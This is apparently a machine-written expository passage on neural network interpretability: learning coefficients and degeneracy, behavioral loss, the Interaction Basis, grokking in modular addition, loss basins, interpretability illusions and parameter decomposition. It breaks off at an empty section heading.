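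If the loss is w², the allowed values of w run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε and λ = 1/2. Adding a weight that doesn't affect the loss multiplies the volume by a constant, so λ stays 1/2. If N_free of a network's N weights don't affect the loss and the rest affect it quadratically, then λ = (N − N_free)/2, and 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss. For the three-neuron network, which has nine weights, this number is 3 if the correct answers at x = 1, 2 and 4 are 3, 6 and 12.

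The count need not be a whole number. A loss of w⁴ gives V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4, so w counts as half a weight. Two weights can also each be free to change alone but not together. Suppose a neuron without a nonlinearity has input weight w and readout weight v, both zero, and the loss is v²w². Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The count is then 1, even though all the second derivatives of the loss are zero at that point. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, prefer the coefficient to the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, because the Hessian is zero both along a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power and along one in which it never rises.

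The theory's preference for degenerate solutions applies to a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it with each example. After n examples, such a learner favours the region with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the loss there and smaller terms are left out. A coefficient lower by 10 can compensate for a loss higher by about 0.07 after 1,000 examples, but only by about 0.00014 after a million. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for the step-by-step training of real networks.

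The coefficient does not distinguish between kinds of degeneracy either. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that for polynomial networks at certain points, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. Exact symmetries lower the coefficient just as data-dependent idle directions do, so one cannot tell from a low value alone whether the idle directions would stay idle on other inputs.

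### Comparing outputs instead of losses

Networks with the same loss can compute different functions. When the correct answers were 2, 9 and 16, for example, the three-neuron network had the same loss with a first readout weight of 3 as with 5, but different outputs. In larger networks, errors on different examples can trade off continuously, and a coefficient based on the training loss would count such trade-offs as idle directions. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which networks in use have often not reached. The three-neuron network was not at a minimum in this example, because a first readout weight of 4 would have reduced its total squared error from 26 to 5.

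Bushnaq and colleagues solve both problems with their behavioral loss. If θ* denotes the network's actual weights, then

L_B(θ) = (1/n)·Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖², summed over the training inputs.

The behavioral loss is zero at θ* wherever training stopped, and it is zero at another setting only if all the outputs on the training data match those at θ*. Changing the readout weight from 3 to 5 gives a behavioral loss of 28. Idle directions are now data-preserving, not just loss-preserving. This requirement is stricter, so the coefficient for the behavioral loss is at least as high as the one for the training loss.

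A further difficulty is the limit as ε goes to 0, which counts only changes that preserve the outputs exactly. Training for a finite time tends to leave an algorithm plus some noise. In transformers that learn modular addition, for instance, removing certain parts can even lower the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop at a finite ε, the noise scale, and define the effective parameter count as

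N_eff(ε) = 2·ε·d log V(ε)/dε,

with V now measured by the behavioral loss.

A single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small, shows how the count depends on the scale ε. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the crossover is near ε = c⁴. (The paper prints it as c^(1/4), which must be a slip.) If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4), and the count is 1/2. If ε is much smaller, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c, and the count is 1. With c = 0.1, the crossover is near ε = 0.0001, and the count is 0.52 at ε = 0.01 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001.

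There is no general rule for choosing ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest fitting it to the research question, for example by using the variation between networks trained from different random starts. They conjecture that a description of a network with all degeneracy at scale ε removed would need N_eff(ε) parameters.

### Three sources of idle directions

To find where idle directions come from, one can write the effect of a weight as a product. Let W_ij carry the activation h_j to neuron i in the next layer, and let p_i be that neuron's total input. A small increase in W_ij changes output k at the rate

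∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i)·h_j.

The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to neuron i's total input, and the table of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian. A combination of small weight changes is idle if the products cancel on every training input, which either factor can cause.

Suppose first that the activations in a layer satisfy a linear relation on all the training data, such as h₂ = 2h₁. Adding 2t to a next-layer neuron's weight on h₁ and subtracting t from its weight on h₂ does not change its total input on that data, since 2t·h₁ − t·h₂ = 0. Each neuron in the next layer can have its own t, so one relation gives one weight direction per neuron that does not affect the outputs. These changes can be of any size, and they do not change any hidden activation on the training data.

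Weight changes based on linear relations between sensitivities do change the hidden activations on the data. In the network tanh(x) + tanh(x), the output is equally sensitive to both neurons' total inputs, so a tiny increase in one input weight cancels the effect of an equal decrease in the other. The cancellation may fail for larger steps. For example, with input weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the output at x = 1 falls from 1.523 to 1.517. Each such relation yields as many candidate directions as each neuron has incoming weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that some may not be truly free.

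Synchronized neurons are ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same training inputs. On x = 1, 2 and 4, both neurons are active in

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2).

The output there is 2x + 3, so the first neuron could compute ReLU(2x + 3) and the second could have a readout weight of 0. At x = −1.5, however, the original network outputs 0.5 and the new one outputs 0. More generally, we can mix synchronized neurons with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the readout weights, as in a linear network, as long as the neurons still switch on for the same data. Besides the usual rescalings, each synchronized pair adds two weight directions that do not affect outputs on the training data. Mixing does change the hidden activations on that data.

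Two attention heads are also synchronized if they have the same attention pattern on all the training data. Their values can then mix in the same way. For heads with 64 components, this adds 8,192 weight directions per pair that do not affect the outputs on that data.

These sources account for all six idle directions of the three-neuron network on its data. The third neuron's activation is always zero, so its readout weight can change without affecting the output. The output is insensitive to the total inputs of the second and third neurons, so both input weights and both biases can also change, at least slightly. The remaining direction rescales the first neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect the three sources to explain every idle direction in larger networks.

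Real activations rarely satisfy a linear relation exactly, so how far the weights can move depends on how much behavioral loss, ε, is tolerated. If activations vary by only about s along some direction, the weights that read from that direction can move by about √ε/s before the loss reaches ε. With s = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, they can move by about 10.

### What happens on unseen inputs

A linear relation between activations may hold on the training data and fail elsewhere. Suppose that h₂ = 2h₁ throughout training and that a neuron in the next layer reads the two activations with weights (3, 1). Its total input is then 3h₁ + h₂ = 5h₁, and many other weights would give the same result on the data:

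| Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Total input at (1, 2) | Total input at (3, 1), unseen | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Bushnaq and colleagues answer this worry with weight decay. The weights (3, 1) are the sum of (1, 2), which lies along the direction in which the training activations vary, and (2, −1), which lies along a direction in which they don't. Shrinking the first part would change the outputs on the training data, so the training loss counteracts the decay there, but shrinking the second part leaves those outputs unchanged. Weight decay should therefore leave weights close to (1, 2), and the network's outputs should hardly change if later inputs move the activations along (2, −1).

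This is a reasonable prediction about trained networks, but the rows of the table are still not interchangeable. If training ends at (1, 2), the network has a definite response to unseen inputs, and a description that implies a different response is wrong about the network.

One construction in the same paper does change the response to unseen directions. To show that ignoring degeneracy can remove connections, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite a layer by transferring each dependent neuron's weights to the other neurons. Since h₂ = 2h₁ on the training data, a weight of 2 on h₂ becomes an extra 4 on h₁, which changes the weights from (1, 2) to (5, 0). This removes a connection, but the output for the unseen direction (2, −1) is now 10 instead of 0. Keeping h₂ instead of h₁ gives weights of (0, 2.5), which are just as sparse but produce an output of −2.5. Weight decay favours neither rewriting,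 so the weight-decay argument cannot support either one.

It does support a description that drops the unseen direction and keeps only the part of the activations along (1, 2). This description is exact even on unseen inputs for a network with weights (1, 2), but not for one that still has weights (3, 1). Researchers could check a particular network by measuring how much of each weight vector lies in unseen directions. Some of this unseen part may well remain, because weight decay is slow. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, typical weight decay shrinks it by one part in 10,000 at each step, so 37% is left after 10,000 steps.

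The reply also applies only to dependent activations. The networks ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(2x + 3) have no weights that read only from an unseen direction, yet they give different outputs at x = −1.5.

### Testing the Interaction Basis

For practical use, Bushnaq and colleagues propose the Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates for each layer's activations. The first step uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most, drops directions with almost no variation, and rescales the rest to vary equally. The second step rotates the remaining coordinates to line up with the directions that affect the output most, and drops those with almost no effect. The Interaction Basis removes degeneracy caused by dependent activations and dependent Jacobians, but not by synchronized neurons. Multiplying the layer's activations by an invertible matrix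 beforehand doesn't change the resulting coordinates, apart from reflections and some exceptional cases.

The derivation assumes that one can average activations and sensitivities separately and treat each layer independently. It also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, where a feature is a direction that represents something the network uses in its computation.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that takes less compute and measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis alone. For each pair of adjacent layers, they estimated how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, then deleted connections, weakest first, until performance dropped. They also searched the remaining connections for modules, which are groups of features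 that interact mainly with each other. The theory gives some reason to expect modules, because idle directions in separate modules cannot interfere as v and w did above. All else equal, a modular network should therefore have a lower effective parameter count.

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, all of which had reached 100% accuracy. In the middle layer, 14 of the leading principal components seemed on inspection to be irrelevant to later layers, compared with 3 of the leading features in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components to keep 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next layer in only three. Its features were no easier to interpret overall, and the modules separated the network's different calculations only some of the time.

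Results were better for five small networks that classified CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. Each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and was right about 47% of the time. In the new basis, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and every layer of every network needed fewer connections than with principal components.

The basis also isolated a direction that separates animals from vehicles, which principal components spread over several directions. Used alone, this direction in the last layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the whole network. Setting the value along the direction to the average for the correct category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers use the direction as expected, though some improvement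 is unsurprising because the intervention supplies part of the answer.

In language models, the method hardly helped. On GPT2-small, a model with 85 million weights, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, already a substantial increase. The new basis allowed slightly more deletions, but the difference was noisy. It did better on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, though the researchers also had more data for computing that model's basis. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components gave much the same result, and most other directions had no clear meaning. The researchers found no modules. In their post presenting both papers, also titled *The Local Interaction Basis*, they call the outcome "mostly a negative result".

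Their best guess is that language models have more features than dimensions, with only a few active at a time. If so, no set of coordinates for a layer can give each feature its own axis, however many idle directions one removes. The failure is therefore evidence against this basis more than against the general proposal. Still, the proposal has not yet produced a clearer description of a language model, as its toy results suggested it could.

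### Degeneracy as a sign of internal structure

Hoogland and colleagues used degeneracy to detect structure without first removing the degeneracy. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers and about three million weights. Their estimator samples weights near the current setting and measures how much the loss rises. The loss rises less when more weight directions do not affect the outputs.

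They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. It then formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and by step 17,000 it had added induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that what followed it then will follow again. Four of the five stages matched recognizable changes, and similar divisions appeared in repeated runs.

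The coefficient sometimes fell during training. In a second transformer, trained to fit linear relationships from examples in its input, it fell while many weights in the final normalization step went to zero and the model began computing its prediction from a few dimensions. The output no longer depended on many other weights, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect this partly explains the fall. But they did not intervene to test whether degeneracy causes structure to form. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), drops "Drives" from the title and describes its evidence for the link as "suggestive".

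Exact values of the coefficient are known only for simple models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives some for shallow quadratic networks to study grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for a broader class. For larger networks, researchers rely on estimates. *Math for AI safety* calls the validation of this work preliminary, although researchers have already used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. Because even an accurate coefficient is a single number, it can indicate when something changed inside a network, but researchers need other methods to find out what changed.

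Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured degeneracy by outputs, much as behavioral loss does. They estimated the volume of weight space around a network in which its output probabilities stay nearly the same, counting each setting of the weights in proportion to how likely it is at the start of training. This volume depends heavily on the data. For example, several pixels are always blank in the set of handwritten digits used with one of their networks, so the weights applied to those pixels can take any value without affecting the outputs on that set.

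They also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was smaller than an ordinary classifier's, even when they measured it on training images where the two networks behaved alike. Degeneracy on the training data can therefore indicate how a network behaves on other data, although this comparison involved only one pair of networks.

In Pythia-31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose found that as the tolerance ε shrank, the volume fell as though every weight mattered quadratically, which would make 2λ equal to the total number of weights. They attribute this to measuring outputs instead of loss, or to their weighting of weight space. Their estimation method may also contribute. It measures how far one can move along random directions, and almost every random direction includes some change that affects the output. The distance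 then shrinks like √ε even if a large share of the weights is idle, so the result does not rule out widespread degeneracy.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing weight directions that hardly affect the loss. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they ranked directions in weight matrices by how sharply the average loss curves along them, using the same approximation as the Interaction Basis, which averages activations and sensitivities separately. In an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels randomized, removing the flattest directions from two layers cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so much of what they removed from this network was noise.

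The same procedure did more damage to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Merullo and colleagues edited three layers, keeping the directions that held 60% of the measured curvature. The model had recited 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards it recited 3.4%. Its scores on other tasks, as a share of the original model's, were:

| Task | Share of original score |
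|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones, and it fell by 78% on companies' chief executives.

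Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A direction that matters greatly for a few inputs and hardly at all for the others looks nearly flat on the whole dataset. Behavioral loss has the same weakness. Changing one output in 10,000 by 5 and no others gives a loss of 0.0025, the same as changing every output by 0.05. The edit discarded 40% of the curvature, so it was much coarser than the noise scale Bushnaq and colleagues have in mind. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. But a smaller threshold on the average would not remove the problem, because a direction that is used rarely enough can fall below any threshold. Before treating a direction as noise, a researcher would also have to check whether removing it changes the output on any individual input.

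## Networks that fit the same training data by different algorithms

A weight change can keep the output right on every training input and still replace the rule that produces it. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a very small example, the model

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

trained with weight decay on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights started at −1 and 1. Within about ten steps they were close to (0, 2), and the training error was almost zero. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved them to about (1, 1). Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 are right on the training example, but (0, 2) ignores the first number and doubles the second, whereas (1, 1) adds the two. Given 3 and 5, the earlier model outputs 10 and the later one outputs 8.

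This is a miniature case of grokking, or long-delayed generalization, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks.

### Grokking in modular addition

Researchers have studied grokking most closely in addition modulo a prime number. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on this task. They trained it on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with strong weight decay. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen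 pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the final network adds. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face:

- The first weight matrix converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
- The attention heads and neurons combine these with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
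- The output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, and add up the results for several frequencies to give each answer a raw score.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers come close. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so its two cosines add up to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. This network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting all other frequencies from the raw scores lowered the loss by 70%, while removing these five from the neurons' output made the network worse than uniform guessing.

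Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only these frequencies in the raw scores. This loss is low once the general algorithm works by itself. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only these frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss is high if the network relies on the general algorithm even for those pairs.

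| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The general algorithm therefore formed over 8,000 epochs without showing in either of the ordinary losses. In four more runs, memorization again ended by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies the same settings to multiplication and reports similar results. Its network memorized the training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The delay between memorization and generalization depends on having little training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026),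 which used 20% of the pairs modulo 97, reports that networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the delay.

### What stays fixed on the training pairs

Once the network has memorized the training pairs, its predicted answers for them stay the same, which requires only that the right answer keep the highest raw score. The probabilities that softmax computes from the raw scores stay nearly the same, because the right answer already has a probability close to 1. But the raw scores can change a great deal, and the loss can change by a large factor.

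Suppose, for example, that all 112 wrong answers have equal scores and the right answer's score is 13.9 higher. Now raise the right answer's score by another 6.9:

| Compared on this pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer | right | right |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| Lead of the right answer's raw score | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| Loss | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

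The change is data-preserving if "output" means the predicted answer, nearly so if it means the probabilities, and not at all if it means the raw scores. Behavioral loss would be about 48 for the raw scores but about 0.00000001 for the probabilities. A data-preserving change is also loss-preserving only if the output includes everything the loss depends on, which a predicted answer does not.

None of these comparisons reliably shows whether the algorithm has changed. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network gets all its training pairs right, its weight updates mostly multiply all the raw scores by a common factor. This lowers the loss but doesn't change the prediction on any input, so it would be odd to call it a new algorithm. Comparing raw scores would count this scaling as a change, while comparing predicted answers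 on the training pairs would miss the switch from memorizing to adding.

The scaling also helps explain the delay. Without weight decay, the scores can grow until the computer rounds the wrong answers' share of the softmax sum to zero, and learning then stops. When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps. They also got grokking without weight decay by replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly. The weights grew during that training, so grokking does not require them to shrink.

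Squared error penalizes outputs that are too large, so a network can't keep reducing it by scaling its outputs up. For this loss, Musat proved that a network that has fitted its training data perfectly stays arbitrarily close to zero training error if weight decay is weak enough. In the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay, the network then moves in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest without raising the error. Its raw outputs on the training data stay fixed during this movement, so the algorithm can change even under a strict definition of "same output". The proof assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, but Musat found the same tendency in small ReLU networks. It was strongest while they were grokking.

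### Whether one algorithm replaces another

Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss shows that the change affects how the network answers the training pairs, not just the unseen ones. At epoch 1,400, the network could still answer the training pairs from memory with the five frequencies deleted. By epoch 14,000, it needed those frequencies to give the same answers, so it was reaching them by different steps.

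Someone interpreting a network therefore cannot ignore a weight change just because it preserves the outputs on the training data. If they ignored all such changes, their description would have to fit both the network that memorizes and the one that adds angles, so it could not include either method.

Later work suggests that the two algorithms are less separate than this implies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. During memorization, many frequencies were already growing at different rates inside each neuron, and together they fitted the training pairs. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. The paper calls the memorizing stage a "perturbed Fourier solution", roughly the final algorithm with a lot of extra material mixed in. So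 this network seems to have reached its final algorithm by removing parts of the memorizing one, not by replacing a lookup table with something unrelated.

*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found that attention already contributed more than the feedforward layer when the network first memorized its data. This contradicts an earlier prediction that the feedforward layer memorizes first and attention takes over later. The way the components represented the numbers did change, and that change was distributed among them.

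The transition can also reverse. Barez and colleagues describe an account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues in which weight decay favours whichever algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights. A general algorithm requires weights of the same size however many training pairs there are, but memorizing requires larger weights with each additional pair. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted, and confirmed, that a network can return to memorizing after it has generalized if it continues training on few enough pairs. They called this ungrokking.

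It seems fair to say the algorithm changed, though gradually and with some of the same material. But saying it changed "entirely" is easier to defend when comparing the start and end than when describing the process, since no single step replaced one complete method with another.

### Comparing all possible inputs

The two algorithms are easy to distinguish by their outputs on all 12,769 pairs, because the memorizing network fails on most unseen pairs while the final network gets nearly all of them right. These pairs are the only inputs for this task, so a change that is data-preserving on the full set is also function-preserving. One could therefore keep the rule that output-preserving changes are harmless, as long as the dataset is complete.

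Testing on only some of the unseen inputs is less reliable. The network that He and colleagues trained first adds the vectors for the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. With 75% of the pairs in the training data, about three quarters of the held-out pairs of different numbers also appear there in reverse order. The memorizing network gets those right and fails on the rest, so its accuracy on held-out pairs could be fairly high before it had learned anything general.

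Even a complete comparison can give different results depending on whether it uses raw scores or predicted answers. One of the other runs by Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. The final networks predict the same answers on essentially all pairs, but their raw scores for wrong answers differ. If all the frequencies had equal weight, an answer off by 8 would get 28% of the right answer's score in the first network and −6% in the second. Most interpreters would probably say the two networks use the same algorithm with different constants.

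Most networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁷⁵ sequences of 16 tokens, and continuous inputs can take infinitely many values. Testing can therefore show that two networks differ, but showing that they agree on every input requires a proof. Such proofs are possible in simple cases, such as two ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but not in general for large trained models.

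Training with weight decay is only limited evidence that a network will be right on untested inputs. In modular addition, weight decay eventually led the network to the right answers on those inputs, but for thousands of epochs before that, the network fit its training data and still failed on other inputs. Its training accuracy did not show how far this process had gone.

### Loss basins and algorithms

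If each setting of the weights is a position in a landscape and the loss is the height there, a basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground. Each algorithm might seem to have its own basin, and grokking might seem to be a move from the memorizing algorithm's basin to the general algorithm's.

An online post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, uses the results of Nanda and colleagues to argue for the claim in its title. On its reading, memorization accounted for nearly all the visible fall in the loss, but the same weight updates were building the general algorithm. A network at a single point in the landscape can thus contain parts of two algorithms, and the shape of the training loss mostly reflects whichever one currently determines the outputs. The post claims that the general algorithm began to form at roughly the start of training. This is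 earlier than the date given by Nanda and colleagues, who found its five frequencies unused during memorization, but it fits the account of He and colleagues better.

One commenter replied with a stricter definition, under which two weight settings share a basin only if internal symmetries connect them. Such settings must share intermediate representations as well as outputs on the training data. Under this definition, every new piece of circuitry starts a new basin, and a network that groks passes through dozens. This restores the link between basins and algorithms, but largely by definition. The post's main point still holds, because the training loss can be flat across many of these basins and so does not show the boundaries between them.

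The local shape of the loss landscape may still contain information that the loss value does not. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports estimates of the local learning coefficient, averaged over 100 runs of a network that learned addition modulo 53. The estimates, computed from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The paper interprets this as a move from a less degenerate basin to a more degenerate one.

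The measured curve supports this interpretation better than the paper's formulas do. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, like this one, the formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution, but the interpretation needs memorization to have the higher coefficient. The two numbers are not really comparable, because the memorization formula treats the input weights as frozen. The paper also warns that trained networks may have lower coefficients than the formula for generalizing solutions predicts.

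Another way to test the picture is to look for a path between two networks along which the loss stays low. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if their outputs are unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as a new background behind an object. They trained one image classifier on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the label, and another on pictures without boxes. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but not the second's. Yet a curved path of low loss connected the two networks, so they were not in separate basins in the ordinary sense. The loss did not stay low along a straight path, even after the researchers reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

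Lubana and colleagues conclude that two networks have different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, once one allows for symmetries such as reordering neurons. The converse is false in general. In Musat's example, the straight line from (0, 2) to (1, 1) has zero training error all the way along, but only the first model ignores x₁. (Commenters on the post also questioned the proof that low-loss paths between different mechanisms exist in general. One of them concluded that it requires a layer with two hidden neurons per training example, which would be 100,000 neurons for 50,000 images.)

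### Language models outside their training data

Researchers can cause the same problem when they simplify a model to understand it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes next in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second layer's attention head by projecting its queries and keys onto only their main directions on a sample of training strings. This amounts to a weight change, because one can build the projection into the query and key matrices.

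With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalized.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that does not depend on any data, making the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it erred in the opposite direction from the previous simplification, slightly exceeding the original's accuracy of about 75%. They found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, although the size depended on what the model had to predict.

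Separately trained models can diverge like the XOR networks, which agreed on four inputs and disagreed elsewhere. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to recognize balanced strings with one type of bracket. On unfamiliar strings, the models fell into groups that followed different rules. Some applied a shortcut only to those strings, so their behaviour on familiar ones did not reveal it. Internal evidence looks more promising in the paper, which uses attention patterns on familiar strings to predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar ones. But such patterns can mislead as causal explanations, since some attention heads that seemed to track nesting worked against the nesting rule.

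The problem also affects explanations of pretrained language models. A popular method describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that such a dictionary mainly covers the directions in which activations vary on the data used to build it. When activations on new data vary in other directions, the explanation becomes less faithful to the model, even though the weights have not changed. The paper supports this with tests on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, using text from other periods and subject areas as well as adversarial inputs.

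*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, recommends testing an interpretation on inputs chosen to preserve the proposed mechanism but break any competing shortcut. A correct interpretation should still predict what the model does on these inputs. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, this meant moving the boxes, which was easy because the researchers had added them. In a language model, the interpreter first has to guess what the shortcut might be.

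## Splitting a language model's weights by what each input needs

Averaging over a dataset can hide weights that only a few inputs need, such as those behind rare facts. Parameter decomposition instead looks at one input at a time. If removing part of the weights leaves the output for an input unchanged, the network does not use that part on that input. The part stays in the description of the network because another input may need it.

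In the three-neuron network 3·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − 2) + 5·ReLU(x − 10), removing the readout weight of 5 leaves the output unchanged at x = 4, where the third neuron is silent, but lowers it by 10 at x = 12. The readout weight of 3 is necessary at both inputs. Knowing which weight directions are idle on one input tells us little about the mechanisms, since eight of this network's nine are idle at x = 4. The pattern across many inputs is a better clue, because it shows which weights the network uses together and which it uses separately.

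Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. It might store this fact in many neurons across several layers, but they contend that a single direction in weight space would still contain it. Removing that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, and at no other time. (Dan Braun, the first author, is not the Braun who studied linear networks.)

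### From attributions to random removal

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components, each as large as the whole network. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: a few components are enough to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component has low rank, meaning that its matrices read from few independent directions, and it spans few layers.

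Together these properties make for a short description of what the network does on each input. With C components, the cost of describing one input is roughly

Σ (log₂C + α·rank), summed over the components in use,

where α is the price of one unit of rank. With 1,024 components, it takes 10 bits to name one of them. Merging two rank-one components that the network always uses together therefore saves 10 bits, because one name replaces two. If α were zero, the cheapest description would be a single component containing the whole network.

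For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and trains their sum to match the original network's output. It recovered the known structure of three small artificial networks. But it needed a lot of memory, the results depended heavily on the choice of k, and gradients can give inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing a component.

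In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. They trained a small function to predict how much of each piece can be removed on each input, and tested its predictions by removing random amounts. This meant they no longer had to choose k or estimate effects from gradients.

The stochastic method gave a different answer from the attribution method for one of the same toy networks, which has 50 neurons and approximates 100 simple functions. Both methods split the first weight matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. The attribution method split the second matrix in the same way, but the stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network uses together, so they are in effect one component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen, in which case the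 split of the second matrix into 100 pieces came from that setting and not from the network's structure.

### Learning coefficients on chosen data

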